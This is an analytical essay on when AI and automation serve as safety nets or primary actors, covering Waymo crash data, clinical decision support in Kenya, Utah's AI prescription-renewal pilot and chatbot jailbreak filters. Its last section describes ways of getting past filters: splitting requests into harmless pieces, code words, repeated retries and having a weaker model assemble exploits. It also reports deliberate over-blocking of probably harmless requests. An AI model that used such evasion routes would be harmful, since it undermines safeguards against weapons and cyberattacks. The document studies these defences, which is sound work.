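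By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. That distance would be enough if nobody had died. Waymo counts crashes that cause death or serious injury together, and its figures imply three of them. At least one appears to have been fatal. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit vehicles stopped at a traffic light, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another vehicle died.

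Each death raises the number of miles required:

| Deaths | Miles needed to show a rate no higher than 1.28 per 100 million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 235 million |
| 1 | 370 million |
| 2 | 490 million |
| 3 | 610 million |

At 4 million miles a week and with one death, Waymo would reach the required distance around the end of 2026, as long as nobody else dies. With three deaths, it would take until early 2028. Waymo therefore hasn't yet driven enough miles to support a conclusion about deaths.

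The national rate is also only a rough target. It includes motorways and country roads, while Waymo's crash comparisons are limited to city streets. It counts deaths per mile, while Waymo counts every crash that involves one of its cars, whoever caused it. If two cars collide and one person dies, the national statistics record one death, but both cars were in a fatal crash. On the same roads, a fair target for Waymo's method is therefore higher than 1.28.

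Another problem is that Waymo changes its software. On the strict view from industrial safety, each changed version counts as a new system, and its miles start at zero. That seems too strict for a small update, but several versions drove the 271.3 million miles, and the latest drove only some of them.

### Waymo's crash record

Less severe crashes are already common enough to compare. Waymo publishes how much its crash rate differs from that of human drivers, both as a percentage and as a number of crashes. Together, these figures imply the following counts for the 271.3 million miles. The 95% intervals are approximate and reflect only chance variation in Waymo's own crashes.

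| Crashes with | Waymo | Average driver | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

The figures for human drivers come from police reports and official mileage estimates for the same areas. They cover passenger vehicles, leave out freeways and give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. Waymo did the analysis itself, using methods it has published in peer-reviewed papers. It must report its crashes to NHTSA, and outside researchers can download the data and repeat the calculation.

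Human drivers don't report every crash to the police, so Waymo assumes that 32% of crashes with injuries are missing and raises the human figure accordingly. Without that correction, the estimate for the average driver would be about 696 crashes with injuries instead of 1,024, and Waymo's reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. The figures for serious injuries and airbag deployments have no such correction, so uncertainty about unreported crashes can't explain the whole difference between Waymo and human drivers.

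The reduction varies a lot by type of crash. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer in which one vehicle hit another from behind. The second figure may be better than it looks. Every rear-end crash involves a car that hits and a car that gets hit, so a car that never ran into anyone, but was hit as often as the average car, would have 50% fewer. Waymo's result is what one would expect if another car hit the Waymo in most of its remaining rear-end crashes. Better AEB in the cars behind would then prevent some of them.

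Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that Waymo's cars travel only on urban roads that the company has already mapped. Waymo answers that it compares its cars with people driving in the same places. This makes the comparison fair for those cities, but it doesn't show how safe the cars would be on a mountain road in snow. Waymo also acknowledges that it can't adjust for the time of day, though crash rates are higher late at night.

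People disagree more about which human driver to use for comparison. The average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones, and ArthurB argued that a driverless car should have to beat a well-rested driver who is paying attention. Another commenter on alyssavance's post, Douglas Knight, replied that the car should be compared with whomever it replaces. A robotaxi may replace a professional driver who is probably sober, but cheap taxis may also keep tired and drunk people from driving themselves.

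Knight's answer seems right for measuring the effect on public safety, which depends on the crashes that would have happened otherwise. ArthurB's standard makes more sense for a passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a ride with a careful friend. Waymo says it can't calculate a crash rate for attentive drivers, because nobody knows how many miles people drive while attentive. It has compared its system with a model of such a driver in specific traffic conflicts, and a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re compared its insurance claims with those of people driving the newest cars. Drivers of the newest cars are a particularly useful baseline, because most new cars have AEB and the realistic alternative to a driverless car is increasingly a person driving a car with AEB.

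### A person as the safety net

Several arrangements fall between AEB and a driverless car. With more advanced driver assistance, the car steers and brakes continuously while the driver watches the road. The car is already the primary actor for those tasks, and the driver is its safety net. While a company is developing a driverless car, a paid test driver watches the road. After the test driver leaves, remote staff can help a car that is stuck or can't interpret a situation, for example by marking which lane is closed. They can rarely prevent a crash that is a second away, so the car must be able to handle emergencies before the test driver leaves.

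Test drivers can fail to catch the software's mistakes. In March 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never recognised her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path. The test driver was looking at a phone. A few months earlier, Uber had reduced the number of employees in each test car from two to one.

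The car was a Volvo with its own AEB, which Uber had disabled whenever its software was driving. To avoid false alarms, Uber had also programmed the software to wait one second after detecting an emergency before braking hard. Both choices relied on the test driver to notice the danger, even though a person, unlike an automatic system, gets bored.

Even a conscientious test driver has a hard job. The average human driver in Waymo's comparison has one injury crash in about 265,000 miles. If a test car makes one mistake in every 10,000 miles that would injure someone, the test driver has to prevent 96% of these crashes to match that average. Someone who drives 100 miles a day would have to step in about once in 100 working days, without knowing which day it will be.

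If the car improves to one such mistake in 100,000 miles, the test driver needs to prevent only 62% of them, but a mistake now comes only once in 1,000 working days, or about four years. Bainbridge's irony applies here, because whether the pair gets safer depends on how much attention the test driver loses as the car improves. Owners of cars with driver assistance are in the same position, but without the training or an employer checking that they are watching.

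A good safety record with test drivers doesn't show that a car is ready to drive alone, because the crash counts measure the car and the person together. Developers need to work out what would have happened each time the person took over. They can replay the situation in a simulation, but the result depends on the simulation's assumptions about how other people on the road would have reacted.

### The law on the final step

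American regulators are starting to assume that nobody will take over from the car. AEB must warn the driver when dirt on a sensor impairs it, but that warning is useless in an empty car. In June 2026 the government proposed dropping the requirement for a brake pedal in highly automated cars, according to Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*. Without a pedal, a passenger would be unable to brake if the system failed.

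Perez (2026) reports in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* that Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, finds it confusing that the government wants to speed up driverless cars while delaying the AEB standard. The policies are less contradictory than they sound, since a driverless taxi has far more sensors than an ordinary car and its maker can restrict it to familiar roads. But the delay affects almost every new car, while driverless taxis still make up a tiny share of traffic.

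The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 puts a standard for the driving itself into law. It requires the government to set safety principles that aim to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and to make British roads safer than they would be without these vehicles. The first aim is close to ArthurB's standard and the second to Knight's.

The first standard is harder to test, because careful and competent drivers have no separate crash statistics. If they cause deaths at half the average American rate, a fleet would need about 470 million miles without a death to show that it matches them, twice the distance needed for the average driver. Waymo's data allow a firmer answer for serious crashes. Its rate is probably at most 15% of the average driver's, so on those streets it meets the standard unless careful drivers have at least 85% fewer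 serious crashes than average. A British regulator would still need evidence from British roads, where cars drive on the left and the weather is worse than in Phoenix.

The Waymo figures also come from cars that were already carrying passengers. Waymo uses a *safety case* (a structured argument with evidence from tests and simulations), not these figures, to decide whether new software is safe enough to release. It then uses the crash record to check whether the argument was right.

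## Medical care: checking a clinician's decisions and renewing prescriptions alone

Mistakes at Penda Health, a primary care provider in Nairobi, Kenya, are much more common than cancers on mammograms or moments when a driver needs automatic braking. Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship. In 2025 Penda and OpenAI tested AI Consult, a tool that checks clinicians' decisions during a visit. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) calls the tool a safety net.

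In a Utah pilot, a chatbot from the company Doctronic has processed prescription renewal requests since January 2026. The plan is for doctors to stop checking each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy, which would make the chatbot the primary actor.

### When AI Consult interrupts

When a clinician finishes typing in certain fields of the patient's record, such as the diagnosis or the medication, the software sends the record so far to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. The model replies with one of three colours, but the clinician still makes every decision. Green means no concerns. Yellow means moderate concerns and shows a bell that the clinician can ignore. Red means a safety-critical problem and opens a pop-up that the clinician has to acknowledge before continuing.

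Penda first considered running the check only when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. By then, clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient and were uncomfortable taking it back.

Penda sets the alert threshold by giving the model written examples of each alert colour. Missing vital signs trigger a red alert. Early versions also gave too many red alerts for gaps in the patient's history. The gaps were real, but filling them all would have changed the clinicians' work too much, so Penda relaxed the threshold.

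Even so, 45% of visits with AI Consult had a red alert at the start of the study. Radiologists would not accept alerts that often, and the alert in Germany's PRAIM study appeared in only 0.9% of examinations. But frequent alerts are more reasonable in clinics where about half of all visits include a treatment error.

### Fewer errors, but no clear benefit to patients

The study covered 39,849 visits to 106 clinicians at 15 clinics. About half of the clinicians had access to AI Consult, and independent physicians looked for errors in the records. The last two columns below are approximate and calculated from the other figures.

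| Type of error | Reduction with AI | Visits per error avoided | Error rate without AI | Error rate with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the history | 32% | 11.3 | 28% | 19% |
| Choosing tests | 10% | 27.8 | 36% | 32% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18.1 | 35% | 29% |
| Treatment | 13% | 13.9 | 55% | 48% |

AI Consult therefore missed 84% of diagnostic errors and 87% of treatment errors, compared with the 51% of crashes that automatic emergency braking doesn't prevent. It is still valuable because there are so many errors to catch. Korom and colleagues estimate that it would prevent diagnostic errors in 22,000 visits and treatment errors in 29,000 visits at Penda each year.

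GPT-4.1's ratings of the visits showed larger reductions of 19% for diagnosis and 22% for treatment. The physicians' figures seem more trustworthy because GPT-4.1 comes from the same company as the model that gave the advice. It may make the same mistakes and so rate care based on them as correct.

The model missed some of the remaining errors, and it flagged others that the clinician didn't correct. An earlier version of the tool gave advice only if the clinician clicked a button. Clinicians used it in about 60% of visits and often ignored advice that was correct and practical. The new version runs automatically, and its effect grew after Penda began encouraging clinicians to use it. If clinicians act on 80% of correct alerts instead of 50%, the same model prevents 60% more errors.

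During the study, the share of visits with an initial red alert fell from 45% to 35%. Clinicians seem to have learned to avoid the mistakes that triggered alerts, so the safety net may have made them more careful. They may also have learned to word their notes in ways that avoided alerts.

*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) cites a study of an AI support tool in 16 Kenyan clinics, the same number as Penda runs. The tool's guidance matched local guidelines in 99% of cases, but it gave actively harmful recommendations in 7.8% of encounters, most often an unsuitable drug. Clinicians adopted all or part of the harmful advice in 59% of those cases, or about 4.6% of all encounters. A follow-up review found that no patient was harmed as a result.

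A false alarm in a clinic can lead a clinician to replace a correct decision with a wrong one, whereas in the example of the million commands it only wasted the administrator's time. Training clinicians to follow the tool therefore increases both its benefits and its harms. The reductions in the table already reflect both, because the physicians counted the errors that remained after any advice had taken effect.

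None of this clearly made patients healthier. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

A later randomised trial by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, also found no clear benefit to patients. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. Experts judged that treatment had failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients with AI support and 2.0% without, according to ReachMD, and the difference was not statistically significant. Clinical decisions did improve, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*.

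The trial was too small to settle the question. If the groups were equal in size, the results are compatible with anything from an 18% fall in treatment failures to a 39% rise, and the true range is wider because each clinician treated many patients. If AI Consult reduced failures by 13%, the same proportion by which treatment errors fell in the earlier study, a trial would need roughly 43,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the reduction.

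Measuring outcomes after two weeks also misses some of the most important catches. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinician, Njeri, who says AI Consult helped her notice a heart defect in a child she would otherwise have sent home. If she had, the child might well have seemed fine two weeks later.

### What Doctronic may renew

State and federal laws reserve prescribing for licensed professionals, but the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive state rules for companies testing AI. Its *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets the terms for Doctronic. The parties signed the agreement in October 2025, and it runs for 12 months, with one possible extension of up to a year.

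The agreement lists 192 drugs, including common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. Doctronic may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days but may not start a new drug or change the treatment. The list excludes controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026).

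That last exclusion is less strict than it sounds, because the memorandum gives metformin and statins as examples of drugs for which recent laboratory results matter, and both are on the list.

Patients prove their identity and upload a photo of the pill bottle or an old label. The system checks a national database for a more recent prescription, then asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs and changes in the patient's health. It refers the patient to a doctor if the dose has changed, the answers conflict or the case is complex. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor.

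### Withdrawing the doctors in stages

The agreement reduces the doctors' role in three stages:

| Stage | Patients | Doctors' review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, after it has gone out |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

In the first stage, a doctor can stop a bad renewal. In the second, the doctor can only correct it afterward, but a quick review may be enough for most of these drugs, because a patient who has taken the wrong pills for two days can usually stop. In the third, doctors see at most 10% of renewals, so they can still measure how well the AI performs but no longer protect most patients.

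If the first 250 patients produce no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is 1.2% by the rule of three. After another 1,000 patients without an error, the limit falls to 0.24%. These limits apply to the average patient, not to each drug. With 192 drugs, the first 250 patients average only 1.3 per drug, so that stage could easily miss a serious problem with a rarely used one.

Fortune (2026) reported a stricter version, in which doctors check the first 250 renewals in each medication category. If the categories are the nine drug classes in the agreement's list, doctors would check 2,250 renewals, giving an overall limit of 0.13% and a limit of 1.2% for blood thinners alone, where mistakes are especially dangerous. This would be a much better test than checking 250 patients in total.

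In the final stage, evidence about the error rate builds up more slowly than the number of renewals suggests, because doctors review only a sample. Suppose Doctronic handles 10,000 renewals a month and doctors review 5% of them. They would have to find no errors for six months to show that the error rate is below one in 1,000. By then Doctronic would have issued 60,000 renewals, and up to 60 of them could have been wrong.

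The agreement also lists measures such as the rate at which doctors agree with the AI, but it doesn't set the rate required to move to the next stage. The state has said only that Doctronic must demonstrate "consistent safety". Setting a number in advance would make it harder to lower the standard later.

### What the doctors found

Utah published results from the first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 91% of its recommendations and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the rest. They considered 69% of the referrals appropriate and 31% too cautious. For 1,000 requests, that gives:

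| | Doctor saw no problem | Doctor saw a reason to hold back | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 655 | 65 | 720 |
| AI referred to a doctor | 87 | 193 | 280 |
| Total | 742 | 258 | 1,000 |

The AI let through 65 of the 258 requests that the doctors hesitated to approve, a miss rate of 25%. Many of these misses may have been harmless, since a doctor's request for a laboratory result doesn't mean the renewal was wrong.

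A second doctor reviewed the disagreements and often sided with the AI. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, at least one of the two doctors considered the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. Neither doctor accepted the remaining renewals, about 22 of the 720. Using that count, the miss rate is about 10%.

The 97% agreement rate is generous because the second doctor reviewed only cases where the first had disagreed with the AI. This review could only raise the rate. If the first doctor wrongly approved a renewal, no second doctor checked it.

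It's fairer to compare how often doctors agree with the AI to how often they agree with each other. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a slide presentation to the medical board, reports that the two rates are equal. This is encouraging, but two doctors can make the same mistake, especially if they both rely on what the AI asked the patient. If the AI never asked about a recent hospital stay, neither doctor would know that a specialist had stopped the drug.

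Doctronic's own physicians did the reviews, though Utah has since started an independent evaluation. About three months in, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The disagreements it had seen carried at most minor-to-moderate risk. The state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

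In July 2026 Doctronic expected to move to fully automated refills soon, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). But seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in its first stage. A doctor was approving every renewal, so the results so far can't show how the AI would perform alone.

### Objections and replies

On April 20, 2026, eleven of the fourteen members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's immediate suspension. They had learned of the pilot only after it launched. They argued that every refill requires a clinical decision, because a patient may have developed side effects or may need a different dose. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, supported the call.

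The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that a doctor was reviewing every renewal, so the programme already met the standard of care. This is a good answer for the first stage, but the board's objection applies mainly to later stages. The officials also offered to share data with the board, and the two sides have since formed a working group.

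The policy memorandum's stronger reply is that ordinary renewals often get little attention. A covering doctor may approve a queue of requests without looking closely at recent results, and pharmacists in most states can give emergency refills based on dispensing records alone. But the memorandum acknowledges that these comparisons are limited. A pharmacist may know the patient, and a full medical record matters most in long-term treatment.

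The state's AI office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share that record or accept a free video appointment, rather than require access to the record. Doctronic would have to ask patients who decline both why they did so. The office also proposed removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, from the pilot and adding safeguards for several other drugs. For example, patients on certain blood thinners would answer questions about bleeding before each refill and see a doctor after about 90 days. Returning a risky drug to doctors seems more sensible than suspending the whole pilot.

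The American College of Physicians (2026) objected that agreement with doctors does not by itself prove safety. It wants independent, peer-reviewed evidence, including on whether the AI misses important problems, before any renewal goes out without a doctor's approval. This seems right, because a needless request for a blood test lowers the agreement rate as much as a missed internal bleed does.

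Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) points out that doctors use expiring prescriptions to get patients in for check-ups. An AI could make every renewal decision correctly and still cause some patients to miss a cancer screening. Michelle Mello, the Stanford law professor who raised these concerns, nevertheless thinks Utah's pilot deserves "thoughtful analysis", according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*.

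It is also unclear who pays when the AI makes a mistake. Under the agreement, Utah won't take action against Doctronic for unlicensed practice as long as the company follows the rules, but injured patients can still sue. Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for the AI. But its terms of service disclaimed liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The state's AI office proposed deleting the malpractice waiver and lifting the cap for renewals. Mello told Marketplace (2026) that courts haven't yet worked out who is responsible.

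The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

### When the alternative is no examination

The FDA had already accepted an AI as a primary actor in 2018, with error rates that look high for that role. The AI, IDx-DR, examines retinal photographs for damage from diabetes and gives a result without a doctor interpreting the images. Patients with a positive result go to an eye doctor, and the others repeat the test a year later.

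Michael Abràmoff and colleagues tested IDx-DR on 900 people with diabetes in primary care offices. Their preset targets were 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity, and IDx-DR achieved 87.2% and 90.7%. It therefore missed about one case in eight, and the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity, 81.8% to 91.2%, extended below the target.

A miss rate of 13% would be disastrous for the AI administrator working alone in the million-command example, because the human it replaces gets 999 in 1,000 commands right. But about half of Americans with diabetes did not see an eye doctor every year, and the miss rate for patients nobody examines is 100%.

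Suppose 100 people have the disease, and eye doctors see half of them and find all 50 cases. IDx-DR would find 87 cases if all 100 people took the test at their ordinary doctor's office. Using it only for the 50 people whom eye doctors don't see would bring the total to about 94. With the same miss rate, the AI would find 44 additional cases among people who otherwise go unexamined, but would lose six if it replaced the eye doctors for the other half. Women in the breast screening trials were like the people who see eye doctors, since two radiologists would otherwise have read their scans.

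A primary actor therefore needs a far lower error rate than a safety net if it replaces someone who does the job well, but a much higher rate can be acceptable if nobody is doing the job. Even then, testing everyone with the AI leads to fewer treated cases than the original 50 if fewer than 57% of the patients IDx-DR flags go on to see an eye doctor. Missed cases are more tolerable here because the disease usually develops slowly, so the next annual test may catch them.

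Utah makes a similar argument for Doctronic. The policy memorandum cites an estimate that 22.1% of adults in the state have no primary care provider, and it links patients not taking their medicines to about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. For someone about to run out of blood pressure pills, an imperfect renewal may be much better than none.

How far this justifies errors depends on how many of the service's users would otherwise go without their medicine. Suppose 3% of the AI's renewals, or 30 in every 1,000, are inappropriate, as the five-month results suggest, and doctors would have made none of these mistakes. If 221 of the 1,000 patients would otherwise have gone without their medicine, the service does more good than harm unless an inappropriate renewal is more than seven times as bad as a gap in treatment. If only 20 would have gone without, the service does net harm if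 an inappropriate renewal is more than two thirds as bad as a gap.

Doctronic could find out by asking patients what they would have done without the service and checking pharmacy records for earlier gaps in refills. Patients without a doctor probably have the most to gain, but they also have nobody else who might notice a bad renewal.

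## Filters that block dangerous requests to chatbots

Unlike the people in the clinics, cars or screening programmes, some chatbot users are trying to make the safety net fail. They want help with a weapon or a cyberattack, and if the chatbot refuses, they reword the request and try again.

Developers train chatbot models to refuse dangerous requests. A filter, which is a separate AI system, reads the conversation and blocks what the model should have refused. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 without its filters handled 94.7% of harmful requests safely and refused none of the harmless requests on sensitive subjects. When it was also given the safety instructions used in Anthropic's own chat app, it handled 99.5% of harmful requests safely and refused 0.3% of the harmless ones.

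Jailbreaks work much more often than plain requests. In tests of Anthropic's first filter in 2025, 86% of jailbreak attempts succeeded against the unguarded model and 4.4% against the model with the filter, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. The filter's conditional miss rate, the share of attacks it let through among those that the model's training had failed to stop, was therefore about 5%.

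That is a good result for a safety net. But Anthropic now offers some models to the public only because it has filters for them, and for those models the filter is the main barrier.

### How the filter works

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version, in which an input classifier read the user's request and an output classifier checked the answer while the model was writing it. Anthropic trained both on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a set of rules in ordinary language. The rules allow help with college chemistry homework, for example, but not with making banned chemicals.

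This version needed 23.7% more computing and raised the refusal rate on harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. NeuronFeed's *Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers block 95% of AI jailbreak attempts* reports that the increase in refusals was not statistically significant. In a test of a prototype, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours without finding a *universal jailbreak*, a method that works on most dangerous questions in a field, but a later contest produced one.

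The two classifiers also shared a weakness, because neither read the request and the answer together. An attacker could split a request into harmless-looking pieces or get the model to answer in code words. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) replaced them with an *exchange classifier*, which reads each answer together with the request. The exchange classifier takes more compute, so a check that takes much less runs first.

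That check is a *linear probe*. It combines numbers the model already computes while writing into a danger score, which takes almost no extra computation. In a long answer, the probe could raise a false alarm at thousands of points. Cunningham and colleagues therefore averaged the score over 16 tokens (words or parts of words) during training, so that one odd word would not block a whole answer.

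If the probe's score is high enough, the exchange classifier also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two scores. In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% of traffic for refusal. The second stage therefore cleared about 99% of the cases it received.

The two stages also make different mistakes. Their scores on jailbreak attempts were less correlated than those of two exchange classifiers, and together they missed fewer attacks. A probe inside the guarded model therefore seems to be a better second check than another language model trained for the same job.

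Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems. A "serious attack" here is one that got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

| System | Added computing, relative to the 2025 design | Serious attacks found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier alone | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without a probe | 28% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
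| Two stages, with a probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is in the extra computing required, which fell from about 24% to about 1%. Anthropic also says that refusals fell by 87%, but that compares a rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025. Compared with the table's figure of 0.073% for the old design, the drop is about a third. The final system also refuses more than the two before it.

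The evidence that the new design is harder to break is also weaker than it looks. If the new design were as easy to break as the old one, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 serious attacks on average, but there would still be about a 12% chance of finding one or none.

### A hundred million messages a day

Suppose 10 million people each send a chatbot ten messages a day, and one message in a million is dangerous. That makes 100 dangerous messages a day, of which the filter catches 95. The columns show two false-alarm rates, roughly those announced in 2025 and 2026.

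| | 0.4% | 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless messages blocked per day | 400,000 | 50,000 |
| Harmless users blocked at least once that day | 390,000 | 50,000 |
| Share of blocks that are correct | 1 in 4,200 | 1 in 530 |
| Needless blocks per user per year | 15 | 2 |

The better filter wrongly blocks hundreds of thousands fewer people a day, but almost all of its blocks are mistakes because dangerous requests are so rare. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in a million for half of the blocks to be correct.

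The filter is still worth having if a dangerous answer does more than about 530 times as much harm as a needless refusal. That is clearly true of help with a biological weapon but probably not of help with a prank on a school website, so there is good reason to keep the list of blocked subjects short.

The last row is an average, and the number of users blocked is based on the assumption that false alarms are spread evenly across users. In practice, someone who asks for recipes may never trigger one, while a virologist may trigger several a day.

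### A model released because of its filter

In April 2026 Anthropic gave its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations that defend software and infrastructure. It had judged existing safeguards inadequate for a wider release, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). On June 9 it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 is the same model as the restricted Claude Mythos 5 but has stronger safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the current pair as also being one model with different safeguards.

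How reliable a filter needs to be depends on whether the model would be released without it. If the model would be public anyway, a filter that stops 95% of attacks is excellent, because every attack it stops is a gain and a miss leaves the world as it would have been without the filter. If the developer would otherwise have withheld the model, the same filter may be unacceptable, because every miss is a harm that the release made possible.

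False alarms also become less harmful. A biologist whose question goes to an older model is no worse off than if Anthropic had withheld Fable altogether. Both changes favour a more sensitive threshold, and Anthropic chose one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls it a "safety margin". Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block any request that doesn't look very clearly safe, including many that are probably harmless.

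For cybersecurity, Anthropic sorts requests into four groups. Its classifiers should block prohibited uses, such as ransomware or sabotage of a water supply. They should also block high-risk work that professionals do legitimately, such as breaking into a client's network to test it. They block a large share of lower-risk work, including searches for flaws that other models could also find. Debugging and installing security updates should get through, though the classifiers block some of this work as a safety margin.

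Anthropic relaxed one of these rules for Fable 5.1, which is allowed to look for flaws in source code. It is still not allowed to look for them in compiled programs, because attackers are more likely than defenders to lack the source code. The filters also cover biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival model.

### When attackers choose the input

An average miss rate is useful if dangerous cases arrive roughly at random, as they do in a pressure vessel or a screening programme. But attackers choose their requests and can retry. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting past the filter, an attacker who made 59 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

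Real attempts to get past a filter aren't independent, because a method that failed once will usually fail again, and one that worked will usually keep working until somebody fixes the filter. Even one serious attack in 198,000 attempts matters, because whoever has it can use it to get most of the dangerous questions answered.

Developers learn more from how much effort it takes to find a working attack. Testers found four methods of getting answers to all eight questions from the 2025 design, spending an average of 27 hours on each. They found none in 1,736 hours of testing the final 2026 system. By the rule of three, finding such a method could still take only about 580 hours of work, which a team of four could do within a month.

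Even that estimate applies only to attackers like the paid testers. They also found no such method against the two-stage system without a probe, but experts outside the programme found several, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

How much the attacker gets also matters, because some jailbreaks make the model's answers much worse. On GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74% normally but 32% under one attack and 49% under another. Anthropic's draft severity scale for jailbreaks includes this under capability gain, which is how far the attack takes someone beyond the tools they already have. The scale also scores how many tasks the attack works for, how easy it is to use and how easily others could find it.

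The last criterion seems questionable for the most capable attackers. An attack that takes months of specialist work scores zero on it, even though a hostile state can put in that time. Anthropic does allow assessors to raise the final rating when the scale understates the risk.

Finally, an attack does less damage if the developer blocks it quickly. On June 12, three days after Fable 5's release, the US government put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Amazon researchers had used Fable 5 to find several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it cut off access for everyone. It then trained a classifier that blocks the researchers' method in over 99% of cases, and access returned on July 1.

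Anthropic found that weaker public models could find the same flaws, so the attack was minor on the company's own scale. The whole model still went offline for 19 days because its release depended on trust in the filter. The new classifier also blocked more ordinary coding requests from harmless users.

Outside tests have not yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable. A contest with about 1,000 hours of work on Fable 5 produced only two attacks, each limited to one task, according to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*. The UK AI Security Institute made some progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short test.

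The testing company Trajectory Labs spent 74 hours trying to reproduce known exploits with Fable 5.1 and got none from the model alone. In four sessions, however, the testers split the task into requests that each looked harmless and had a weaker model help turn the results into an exploit. Anthropic replies that weaker models could probably do as well without Fable 5.1. That may be true of old, well-documented flaws, but the method exposes a limit of any filter that judges one conversation at a time.

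### What happens after a flag

A flag doesn't have to lead to a refusal. When Fable's filter triggers, an older Claude model usually answers instead, and the user gets a notice. The less a response costs a harmless user, the more often a developer can afford to trigger it:

| Response to a flag | Cost of a false alarm to the user | How often it happened |
|---|---|---|
| A second classifier checks | None that the user would notice | 5.5% of traffic (Sonnet 4.5 trial) |
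| A weaker model answers | A somewhat worse answer | Under 5% of sessions (Fable 5) |
| Refusal | No answer | 0.05% of traffic (Sonnet 4.5 trial) |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because a session can contain many messages and Fable's filters cover more subjects. But the same logic applies to the example of 100 million messages. Suppose a more sensitive threshold would catch 99 of the 100 dangerous messages instead of 95, but raise the false-alarm rate from 0.05% to 0.4%. That is 87,500 more false alarms for each additional dangerous message caught. If users lose ten minutes to each needless refusal, they lose about 14,600 hours per additional catch. If they lose one minute to each needless switch to a weaker model, they lose about 1,460 hours, which is much easier to justify.

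Diverting dangerous messages to a weaker model works only if that model is nearly harmless. If its answers did 5% as much harm as the stronger model's, diverting 99 dangerous messages would prevent slightly less harm than refusing 95. SC Media reports that Anthropic's automated attacks succeeded in 56.6% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5's fallback at launch, and in 5.4% against Fable 5, though the tasks were mostly simple. According to *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), every successful attack in the later tests of Fable 5.1 ran on the fallback model.

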